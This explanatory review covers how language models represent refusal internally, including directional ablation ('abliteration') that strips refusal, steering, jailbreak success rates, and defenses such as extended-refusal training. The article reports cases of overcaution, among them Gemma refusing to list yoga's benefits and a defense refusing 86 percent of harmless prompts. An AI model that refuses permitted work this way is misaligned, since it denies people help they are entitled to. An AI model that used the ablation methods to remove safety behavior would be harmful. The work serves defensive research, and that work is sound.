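# How output format affects where a trained behavior is represented inside a language model

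## Background: activations, directions and output formats

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal can take more than one form. If a user asks how to break into a secured building, one model might reply in a single line that it cannot help. Another might start with a few neutral sentences on how buildings control access, then decline to explain how to get past the controls, and end by explaining that a break-in could hurt people. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) calls the second form an extended refusal.

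Output format is the form of a reply rather than its content: its length, the order of its parts, its opening words, and the type of text, such as prose, code or a single letter. Two models that refuse the same requests in different formats might differ only in their outputs, or they might also differ internally, with refusal concentrated in a small part of one model and spread over many parts of the other. The same could be true of sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them) and of the personas that models adopt. How concentrated a behavior is has some practical importance. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traced refusal to a fairly small share of a model's weights, and suggests this concentration as a plausible reason why further training can so easily undo safety training.

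### Tokens, layers and training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The model has a stack of layers between input and output, around 20 in a small open chat model and 80 in a large one. At each layer and each token position, the model holds a vector called an activation, often made up of several thousand numbers.

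The running activation vector that each layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. At each position it starts as a learned vector for the token itself, and every layer then makes two additions:

x ← x + Attention(x at this position and all earlier ones)

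x ← x + MLP(x at this position)

The attention step has several heads that work in parallel, each carrying information from some token positions to others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs are the model's components. Since each step only adds to the vector, the activation at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far, and a researcher can ask how much of it came from a particular head.

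Pre-training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning is one way to turn it into a chat model. Developers collect prompts with target replies and adjust the model's weights so that it predicts each token of the target, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training reduces the quantity

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

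where yₜ is the t-th token of the target reply. Every token of the reply contributes a term to this sum, and that is how format could matter. In a one-line refusal the very first token already separates refusing from complying, because a helpful answer seldom opens with "I cannot". In an extended refusal the opening tokens belong to an overview that a helpful answer might share, and the tokens that express the refusal come perhaps fifty positions later. So the two formats put the training signal in different places. This is a reason to expect different internal traces, but it is not evidence of them. A model could settle on refusing while it reads the prompt and simply express the decision later in one case than in the other.

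### Directions and how to test them

An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space of that many dimensions, and a direction is a vector in the same space. The most common way to find an interesting one is to run the model on two contrasting sets of examples and subtract the averages. For refusal the sets are usually harmful and harmless prompts:

r = mean(x over harmful prompts) − mean(x over harmless prompts)

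The difference-in-means direction, r, is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, r would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Researchers call r the refusal direction when changing activations along it changes whether the model refuses.

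Steering makes such a change by adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

With α = 1, the harmless average moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1), where the activation for a typical harmful prompt lies. If the model then refuses a harmless request, moving the activation along r was enough to cause the refusal.

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction, to test whether a behavior depends on it:

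x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one. A harmful prompt's activation of (3.2, 0.7) becomes (0, 0.7). If the model still refuses, its refusal of that prompt did not depend on that direction.

A probe leaves the model alone. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, in the common linear case by learning a weight vector w and an offset b:

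p = σ(w · x + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p is the estimated probability that, for example, the prompt is harmful.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation carried enough information to shift the answer. If nothing changes, the information was somewhere else. A full experiment repeats the replacement over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

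A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) names this as a main limitation of the approach. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates it with a very small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, a second holds i + j + k, and a third holds k, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, yet changing that unit would never alter the output. A flexible probe may also succeed because it can fit patterns itself. One check that Barez and colleagues describe is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

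Interventions such as steering, ablation and patching show that a behavior depends on some part of the model, but it takes care to work out what kind of dependence it is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two ways to patch. Copying activations from a run that shows the behavior into a run that does not tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behavior needs them. The two tests can give different results. If a behavior requires two heads at once, disrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behavior back, but disrupting one has no visible effect because the other still produces it. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. The paper mentions backup heads that become active when the usual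 ones fail, and cites one measurement in which the backup made up about 70 percent of the lost effect.

A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a direction. Successful steering is also imperfect evidence that the model does use it. Barez and colleagues note that the added vector may act through pathways the model does not normally use.

### Four senses of "localized"

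Researchers often call a behavior localized if it is concentrated, or distributed if it is spread out. These terms are incomplete unless they specify where, because a behavior can be concentrated in a few directions, token positions, layers or components, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared three chat models with their base versions on harmful requests and measured how many directions were needed to describe the change in activations. Between 12 and 17 directions accounted for 95 percent of the variance, in spaces of more than 3,500 dimensions. Contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English against French, were also concentrated, with counts only about two to three times as large. Variance is also a poor guide to a direction's effect on behavior. In Llama-3.1 8B, ablating the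 top-ranked direction lowered the refusal rate from 0.97 to 0.84, while the rate was 0.99 after ablating the second-ranked one.

Token positions matter because a model may represent a request as harmful at one position and represent its refusal at another. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Under some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal), the model stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful.

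The evidence points to the middle layers of the network, though the exact layers differ between studies. *Localizing Safety Alignment* transplanted weights between models and found that layers 8 to 11 mattered repeatedly. *Tripwire* (2026) counted neurons that a statistical test had linked to safety. These neurons were most common in layers 12 to 16 in two Llama models and mostly in layers 15 to 21 in Qwen2.5 7B, with almost none in the early layers. The two methods measure different things, so some disagreement is expected.

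The fourth sense of "where" is which model components carry the behavior. The transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment* transferred refusal mainly through the MLPs. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examined models that reason before answering and found that only a small fraction of attention heads pushed strongly against refusal.

A behavior can be localized in one sense and distributed in another. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation at the last token of the prompt measures more than 2 along a direction r̂. On a harmful prompt, thirty heads, three in each of ten layers, each add 0.1 along r̂, for a total of 3. Disabling one head lowers the total to 2.9, and disabling all three heads in a layer lowers it to 2.7, so the model still refuses in both cases. Ablating r̂ at that token, after the last of these heads has written, lowers the total to zero, and the model stops refusing.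 Refusal in this model is localized in direction and token position but distributed over layers and components. Conversely, if a single head writes along five perpendicular directions and any one of them is enough to trigger refusal, refusal is localized in one component but distributed over directions, so it survives the ablation of any one of them.

Something like the first case occurs in real models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identified a direction common to refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, then looked for the heads whose output aligns with it. Those heads clustered in the last fifth of the layers in the Llama and Qwen models, but were scattered between about 12 and 60 percent of the way through the Gemma model. So it is incomplete to say that a format "spreads out" refusal without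 saying what the refusal is spread over.

### The format choices

Researchers have varied or compared five features of format:

- Length, for example a refusal of one line against one of several paragraphs.
- The order of explanation and verdict. A reply can refuse and then give reasons, or give reasons and then refuse. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are an extreme case of the second order.
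- The variety of opening words, meaning whether the training refusals all begin with the same phrase or with many different ones.
- Fixed marker text, which stands in the same place in every conversation. Chat templates put such markers around the user's message, and some models enclose their reasoning in a pair of tags. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found attention heads that attend to an empty pair of these tags and support refusal when the model answers without reasoning.
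- The type of text, such as advice in prose, computer code, or a single letter in a multiple-choice test.

Each of these can appear in the replies a model trains on and in the text researchers later use to measure it. Chat models normally run with a chat template and base models without one, so the simplest comparison between them mixes the effect of safety training with the effect of the template. When Nakamura gave both versions the same template, the count of directions fell by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, depending on the model, so much of the apparent spread had come from the test's formatting. Varying only the test format can show that a measurement is sensitive to format, but not that the training format changed what the model learned.

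### The single-direction result

Much of the research on these questions goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Some families were trained to refuse by fine-tuning on example replies, and others by preference optimization, which trains a model toward replies that people or other models rate more highly. For each model, the researchers computed difference-in-means directions between harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and positions, and kept the one that most clearly affected refusal and had little effect on anything else.

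That one direction passed both kinds of test in every model. Ablating it made the models refuse harmful requests far less often. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

This is strong evidence of localization in direction, but much weaker evidence of localization in the other three senses. The ablation acted at every layer and token position, so its success doesn't show at which layers or positions the direction matters. The addition acted at a single layer, but also at every position. The best direction came from the last token before the reply in nine of the 13 models, and from layers between about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network. Arditi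 and colleagues looked closely at individual components only in Qwen 1.8B. They identified the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the direction and found that these heads normally attend to the user's instruction. Identifying the top eight doesn't show how much the remaining heads contribute.

They also considered whether the direction might represent only the words of a refusal. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction can do little more than make a particular next token, such as "I", more likely. With the direction ablated, Llama-3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked, which suggests that the ablation had not simply blocked the phrase. They left open whether the direction represents refusal or something closer to "harm" or "danger", and they presented the work more as an existence proof than as a careful account of how best to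 find such directions.

To find out where the direction comes from, Arditi and colleagues also took it from each of four chat models and measured how strongly it appeared in the corresponding base model. It appeared strongly on harmful prompts and weakly on harmless ones, much as in the chat model. They concluded that safety training repurposes an existing direction rather than building one from scratch.

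Later results qualify this. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction in the base model and found that it was quite different from the chat model's. It also transferred badly. In the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, ablating the chat model's own direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 0.98 to 0.01, but ablating the base model's direction only cut it to 0.95. A direction separating true from false statements stayed nearly the same through training. The two findings on refusal are compatible, because the chat model's direction can already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model without being the main direction that separates them there. If so, training has a considerable effect on which direction ends up controlling refusal, and the training format could influence the result.

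Other researchers dispute how far a single direction accounts for refusal, even within a finished chat model. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied refused in very uniform language. Llama and Gemma models typically opened with "I cannot", Yi models with "I'm sorry", and Qwen models with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". These openings were so regular that the researchers could estimate the chance of a refusal from the probability of one or two possible first tokens. Because the format varied so little, the experiment could not separate properties of refusal in general from properties of refusals that begin with a stock phrase.

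## Long refusals that explain the topic first

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Harethah Abu Shairah and three colleagues trained models to give long refusals that begin by explaining the topic, then tested whether ablating a single direction still stopped the models from refusing. ("Abliteration" is a common name for directional ablation made permanent in a model's weights.) It mostly did not. This is good evidence that the form of the training replies matters, but it is much less clear which feature of the form is responsible or what changed inside the models.

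### The hypothesis and the training data

The researchers proposed a reason for the single-direction result. Typical refusals are brief and formulaic, and the researchers suspected that training on them leaves a concentrated signature in the activations, which a difference-in-means direction easily captures. If so, a model that learns to refuse at greater length and with more content should have a more diffuse signature, and ablating one direction should reduce its refusals less.

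Their extended refusals follow the same three-part pattern as the earlier example about a break-in. If a student asks for help passing off a classmate's essay as their own, the reply might contain:

1. A neutral overview: "Schools often check essays by comparing them with published texts and with other students' work."
2. An explicit refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't help you hand in someone else's essay."
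3. An ethical reason: "Presenting another person's writing as your own is dishonest, and it could get both of you into trouble."

GPT-4o wrote refusals of this kind for 4,289 harmful prompts from four public collections. The refusals ranged from 67 to 195 words and averaged 111. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers so the models would keep answering harmless requests. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the split as 4,268 and 5,732.) They then fine-tuned three chat models (Llama-2 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B) on the combined data.

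The test used 550 harmful questions from the public CatQA dataset. For each model, the researchers computed candidate directions at every layer and at several token positions near the end of the prompt. They reported results for the direction whose ablation lowered refusal the most while leaving at least 70 percent of replies coherent. The refusal rates after ablation are therefore close to a worst case, but only for single directions found this way.

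### Refusal rates and costs

| Model | Refusal before and after ablation (%) | Coherent replies after ablation (%) | MMLU before and after (%) | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, extended refusal | 100.0 → 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
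| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusal | 100.0 → 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusal | 100.0 → 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

For all three models, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 78 to 80 percentage points in the original version, but by only 3 to 9 points in the version with extended refusals.

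Fine-tuning on the new format made the models slightly worse even without ablation. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 2.1 to 2.6. The fine-tuning also changed the length of replies to harmless requests. On a sample of 1,000 everyday prompts, Llama-2's average reply shrank from 183 words to 93, while the averages for the two Qwen models roughly doubled. Abu Shairah and colleagues could not tell whether the extended refusals, the ordinary instructions or the small size of the Qwen models caused the longer replies.

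After ablation, the extended-refusal models tended to lose more general ability than the originals. The researchers took this as a sign that refusal had become intertwined with the rest of the model. Llama-2 and the smaller Qwen model lost about 5 points on MMLU, but Qwen2.5 3B lost only 0.5, less than the 1.6 points its original version lost. Ablating the chosen direction in that model had little effect on refusal or on anything else.

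*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) ablated refusal directions in four models and found that the models generally became worse at harmless mathematics and reasoning problems. Even a large decline doesn't show that refusal is distributed over several directions, because a single direction can affect both refusal and reasoning.

### What the refusal rate measures

The "refusal rate" in this experiment is the share of replies judged harmless. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, was instructed to judge whether each text was safe or unsafe, not whether it contained a refusal. Llama Guard, a second classifier that also judges safety, produced similar figures for the ablated extended-refusal models, between 89.3 and 94.6 percent.

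For short refusals this makes little difference, because a model that stops refusing usually goes straight to the harmful answer. But an extended refusal is designed to open with a harmless passage. A model could stop refusing but still start with a neutral overview, and the judge would still label the reply safe. One example in the paper suggests this. When asked about credit card theft after ablation, the original Qwen2.5 3B listed real techniques. The extended-refusal version neither helped nor refused. It made general remarks about card information and the law protecting it, then ran its words together and ended in strings of the digit 1.

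Incoherent replies can explain only a small part of the result. If the coherence scores cover the same replies as the refusal rates, 10.9 percent of Llama-2's replies were incoherent. Even if the judge counted all of those as refusals, 81.8 percent of the replies would still be coherent and safe. The same calculation gives 89.6 percent for Qwen2.5 3B and 92.9 percent for the 1.5B model. But the calculation does not separate coherent refusals from coherent overviews that never reach a refusal.

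Evasive replies can make a large difference to measurements like these. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defenses against ablation and scored the quality of replies as well as their harmfulness. Two of the defenses would have ranked among the best on harm score alone. One lowered Gemma-2 2B's harm score to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 17 percent of the model's replies answered the question. The other lowered Llama-3.2 1B's score to 0.003, but that model refused 86 percent of the harmless prompts in the test.

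### The distance between harmful and harmless prompts

Abu Shairah and colleagues also compared the models' final hidden states before and after ablation. They reduced these states to their main directions of variation and measured the distance between the average for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones. Ablation shortened this distance by 28.7 to 33.9 units in the original models and by 7.7 to 13.7 units in the extended-refusal models. They argued that the extended-refusal models kept refusing because their activations still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

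These are absolute losses, and the starting distances were not always equal. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the original model lost 28.8 units, or 37.8 percent, and the extended-refusal version lost 10.0 units, or 13.4 percent. These figures imply nearly equal starting distances of about 76 and 75. Extended refusals therefore reduced the loss in this model by about two thirds, in both units and percentage terms.

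The pattern is different in Llama-2, where ablation reduced the distance between the two averages from 112.0 to 83.3 (26 percent) in the original model and from 74.6 to 61.0 (18 percent) in the extended-refusal version. Much of the difference in absolute losses arises because fine-tuning had already brought the averages a third closer together before any ablation.

The Llama-2 figures also cast doubt on the researchers' explanation. After ablation, harmful and harmless prompts were still 83.3 units apart in the original model, compared with 61.0 in the extended-refusal model. Yet the original model refused 20.7 percent of harmful requests and the extended-refusal model refused 92.7 percent. Fine-tuning may have changed the overall scale of the activations, so comparing the percentage of separation each model kept is probably safer. But one kept 74 percent and the other 82 percent, which seems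 too small a difference to explain such different behavior.

This distance also can't show how many directions refusal occupies, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector. Suppose the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Ablating the first axis leaves (0, 4), so the distance falls by 20 percent. Ablating the direction of (3, 4) reduces the distance to zero, however many directions the behavior uses. A loss of only 13.4 percent suggests that the ablated direction, which would have come from another layer or position, was poorly aligned with the difference at the end of the network. That is a real change from the original model, but it could happen whether refusal uses one direction or fifty.

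### A control with short refusals

A weakness of the main comparison is that the extended-refusal models had received extra training on thousands of harmful prompts, while the original chat models had not. Any additional refusal training might have made refusal harder to ablate, whatever the replies looked like.

The October 2025 revision of the paper includes a test of this. The researchers fine-tuned three more versions of Qwen2.5 3B, each on only one part of the extended refusals, and then ablated them:

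| Training replies | How the replies open | Do they state a refusal? | Safe replies after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | Stock apology | Yes | 17.8 |
| Overview only | Words about the topic | No | 81.1 |
| Ethical reason only | Words about the topic | Not directly | 86.2 |
| All three parts | Words about the topic | Yes, in the middle | 90.9 |

The descriptions of the openings are based on the sample replies in the paper. Short refusals gave almost no protection compared with the model without extra training, which scored 15.1. So more refusal training is not enough, at least in this model, and what the replies contain or how they are written matters.

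The other results are some evidence against the idea that refusals must be long or come after an explanation. Training on ethical reasons alone provided most of the protection of the full format, even though those replies were shorter and had no overview before the refusal. The full format did better by 4.7 points, or about 26 of the 550 questions, but with one score per version, it is hard to know how much of that difference would appear again in a second training run. When Brugere and colleagues trained each of their defenses three times, one defense's combined score on Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.416 with a standard error of 0.197.

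The resistant versions also all learned from replies that open with words about the topic, whereas the version that failed learned from replies that open with an apology. The opening words might therefore explain the whole pattern. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) develops this explanation. We can't tell from the table whether it is right, because the replies with different openings also differ in length and content.

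For the version trained only on overviews, the training replies to harmful prompts contained no explicit refusals, yet 81.1 percent of the model's replies counted as refusals after ablation. It may have learned to change the subject to general background, which is a different behavior from refusing and need not depend on the same direction. If so, the model had little explicit refusal for ablation to remove, and the high rate does not mean that ablation failed.

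Models can learn to withhold help in this way. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on a refusal statement, on a rationale, and on both. Models trained on rationales alone complied with at most 3 percent of harmful test requests and answered 64 to 78 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful. These figures measure the models' behavior but don't show how the models represented it.

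*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) offers some support for the general pattern from a different kind of training. It ablated seven versions of a model whose developers had built safety into pre-training in different ways. The versions that relied only on refusal examples were the most fragile, and those that combined filtered, rephrased and specially tagged text were better protected. But the versions differed in much more than the format of their refusals, so the comparison cannot show that format caused the difference.

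### Does surviving ablation mean that refusal is distributed?

Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the effect both as distributing refusal across token positions and as dispersing it across many dimensions of the activations. The experiments support the first description much better than the second.

An extended refusal occupies more positions in the reply, and models trained to give one seem to depend less on the first few tokens. In one example, a user tells the model to begin with a set phrase and then give the answer. The original Qwen2.5 3B complies, while the extended-refusal version begins with roughly the same phrase but then refuses. The extended-refusal version was also more robust to jailbreaks in general, and their success rate on the WildJailbreak test fell from 93.8 to 41.0 percent. It still refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests after over 1,400 steps of training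 on harmless data, while the original deteriorated within a few hundred. These results are consistent with a model that can start refusing at many points in a reply, but they are behavioral, and the researchers did not trace which positions carried the refusal internally.

The claim about dimensions rests mainly on the failed ablation, which has several other possible explanations. One is that refusal still depends on a single direction, but at a later position. A model trained to open with an overview might compute whether to refuse only when the overview ends. The candidate directions came from the end of the prompt, so they could have missed the important one. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives some support for this, because in models that reason before answering, the refusal directions at the end of the prompt were generally quite different from those within the reasoning.

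Refusal might also depend on only two or three redundant directions rather than many. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that several components of refusal remained after ablation even in models with no special training of this kind. Brugere and colleagues describe a defense that survives the ablation of one standard direction but fails when researchers ablate several together. Ablating one direction could not have distinguished that defense from one that spreads refusal over hundreds.

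Their own method, INSEP, shows that a model can keep refusing after ablation without any change of format. They trained models to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference-in-means direction, while reproducing the refusals they already gave, sometimes after a compliant opening. In Qwen2.5 7B, this training lowered the average harm score after ablation from 0.801 to 0.052. The direction no longer separated the prompts well, so removing it had little effect. Extended refusals might work similarly, by making the direction harder to estimate rather than by adding more directions.

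Results can also differ for the same model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested directions from three places on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. One turned 4 percent of refusals into coherent answers, another none, and the third removed 88 percent but left the text incoherent. The researchers concluded that refusal in this model is distributed. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports removing most refusals from the same model with a single direction. Differences in the prompts, the estimates or the standard of coherence may explain the disagreement.

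Later work on defenses has not resolved this for extended refusals. Brugere and colleagues note that the method's developers tested it only against the usual kind of direction, but left it out of their own comparison of seven defenses. The strongest evidence for it therefore still comes from the original three models.

### Separating length, order and opening words

A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same harmful prompts and ordinary instructions, changing one feature of the refusals at a time. The responses could be short or long, refuse before or after the explanation, and open with the same words every time or with different ones. Combining these options gives eight versions.

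A reply's length, the position of its refusal, and its use of a stock opening can be varied separately. A long reply can open with a stock apology and then give the overview and the reason. A short one can put a brief explanation first, as in "Essays should be a student's own work, so I can't help with this." Replies that refuse at the end can still share a uniform opening, such as "Here is some background." This last kind is particularly useful because it shows whether stock openings cause a problem because they are repeated or because they already reveal the refusal.

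Long replies also contain more tokens to train on, so a fair test of length needs versions with equal amounts of training text. The models should also refuse about equally often before ablation, as they roughly did when Labunets varied only the opening words. Each version needs several training runs. *Refuse without Refusal* provides part of this design because it varied both the components of a refusal and the position of the refusal statement.

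The measurements would also need to change. A judge should record separately whether a reply refuses, gives harmful help, or does neither. Researchers should compute directions from positions throughout the reply as well as from the prompt, and estimate how many of those directions refusal depends on. If length matters more than the opening words, long refusals should resist ablation even when they all open with the same apology. If the opening words matter more, short refusals with varied openings should resist it and long ones with a stock opening should not. If refusal in the resistant models depends on a single direction that appears only after the overview, the longer format has moved refusal to a later position without spreading it over more directions.

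## How repeated opening words concentrate refusal

The opening words of the training replies might explain why some versions of Qwen2.5 3B resisted ablation in the control experiment. Labunets proposes that if every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, the loss on that token pushes the model's activations in nearly the same direction for every harmful prompt, which concentrates refusal in a few directions. Varied openings would push the activations in more varied directions, so ablating any one direction should remove less of the refusal.

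The mathematics is simple at the last layer but much less certain in earlier layers. The experiments, all on one small model, mostly agree with the prediction, but they don't completely isolate the effect of the opening words.

### How uniform refusals are

Refusals tend to start the same way. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, collected open-ended answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Of 3,713 refusals by Llama-3.1 8B, 99.5 percent began with the token "I", compared with 1.7 percent of the replies that did not refuse. Of 375 refusals by Qwen3 8B, 94.4 percent began with "I" or "As". The percentages for refusals are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and could have missed unusually worded ones.

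Safety training data is also repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared three public collections of safety replies with a sample of 100,000 ordinary replies and found that the safety replies were less varied on every measure. In WildJailbreak, a collection that Labunets also uses, 4.8 percent of two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5 percent in the ordinary replies. These figures describe whole replies, so they do not show how often each first token occurs.

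*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4 percent. But the argument below depends on the first token, which is still "I" if a model switches from "I'm sorry" to "I can't".

### The push from the first token

Suppose a model has read a harmful prompt and is about to produce the first token of its reply. Let h be the activation at the last layer and at that position. The output layer has a vector wₖ for every token k in the vocabulary, and these vectors are the columns of a matrix W. The model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities:

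o = Wᵀh + b

pₖ = exp(oₖ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

If the training reply starts with token r, the loss on that token is

ℓ = −log pᵣ = −oᵣ + log Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

The next step is to ask how the loss responds to each score. Through the second term, raising the score of any token k increases the loss at the rate pₖ. The target token also appears in the first term, which adds −1 to its rate. The full list of rates is therefore p − eᵣ, where eᵣ is a vector with a 1 for token r and 0 for every other token. Since h affects the loss only through the scores, the chain rule gives the gradient at the last layer:

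g = W(p − eᵣ) = Wp − wᵣ

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so lowering the loss means moving h the opposite way, along wᵣ − Wp. This moves h toward the target token's vector, wᵣ, and away from Wp, the average of all the token vectors weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each token.

If all the refusals start with the same token, the first part is identical for every prompt, and the pushes can differ only through Wp. They will be nearly parallel if the model makes similar predictions for all the prompts. (If it already gives almost all the probability to r, then Wp is close to wᵣ and there is hardly any push left.)

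Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", whose vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on each of two harmful prompts. If both training refusals start with "I", both pushes are (0.9, −0.1, −0.8). If the second refusal starts with "Sorry", its push is (−0.1, 0.9, −0.8). Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here it falls from 1 to 0.32, staying above 0 because both pushes lead away from "Sure". So even different openings can leave a common component in the gradients, as long as the model starts from similar predictions.

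Multiplying by W can also remove variety. The error p − eᵣ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, while h has far fewer (2,048 in the model Labunets studied). *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that this bottleneck severely distorts the gradients that reach the rest of a model. Two different opening tokens might also have similar vectors, so that using both would add little variety at the last layer.

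### From the gradient to a change in activations

The push above is the change in h that would lower the loss most directly. But training changes the model's weights, and the activations move only as a result. Let J be the matrix that describes how each number in h responds to a small change in each weight. For one small training step of size η on one example,

change in h ≈ −η J Jᵀ g

Jᵀ first turns the gradient for the activation into a gradient for the weights, and J then turns the resulting weight change back into a change in the activation. The combined matrix JJᵀ can rotate and stretch the gradient, and it differs from prompt to prompt. The activations for two prompts could therefore move in somewhat different directions even if their gradients are the same.

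Labunets measured these changes as well as the gradients. For each example, Labunets took one tiny step (η = 10⁻⁶) on the first-token loss, recorded how the activation changed at each layer, and then restored the original weights. The recorded changes are called activation updates in the rest of this section.

They are closer to real training than the gradients are, but they still leave out a lot. In ordinary training, a step on one example also moves the activations for every other prompt, and the effects of thousands of steps accumulate. The measurement also ignores the later tokens in the refusal, which all contribute to the loss and could add directions of their own.

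### Stable rank and the count of opening tokens

To compare how concentrated different sets of vectors are, Labunets puts one vector in each row of a matrix M and computes its stable rank:

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The numerator is the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. The squared singular values σ₁², σ₂², … divide this total among perpendicular directions, and σ₁² is the largest share any one direction can carry. If all the rows lie along one line, the stable rank is 1. If three perpendicular directions split the total equally, it is 3. A direction with a tiny share hardly affects stable rank, though it adds a full 1 to ordinary rank.

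For the opening tokens, the calculation is exact. Make a matrix with one row for each of N refusals and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and put a 1 where the refusal's first token is. Every row contains a single 1, so the squares add up to N. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are simply the number of times each token occurs. This gives the lemma:

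stable rank of the target matrix = N / (count of the most common first token)

Here are three ways to distribute the first tokens of 80 refusals:

| First tokens | Largest count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One token for all 80 | 80 | 80 / 80 = 1 |
| Four tokens, used 40, 20, 10 and 10 times | 40 | 80 / 40 = 2 |
| Sixteen tokens, used 5 times each | 5 | 80 / 5 = 16 |

The second case has four openings but a stable rank of only 2, because half of the refusals still start the same way. Adding rare openings would not raise the stable rank while the most common one keeps its share. The openings that Epifantsev and colleagues counted give a stable rank of about 1.005 for Llama-3.1 8B and between about 1.06 and 2.1 for Qwen3 8B, depending on how Qwen3's refusals divide between "I" and "As".

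### Why a higher stable rank might weaken ablation

Labunets defines the refusal residual of a harmful prompt as the activation on that prompt minus the average activation on harmless prompts. ("Residual" has a different meaning here than in "residual stream".) The average of the refusal residuals is the difference-in-means direction, which ablation removes.

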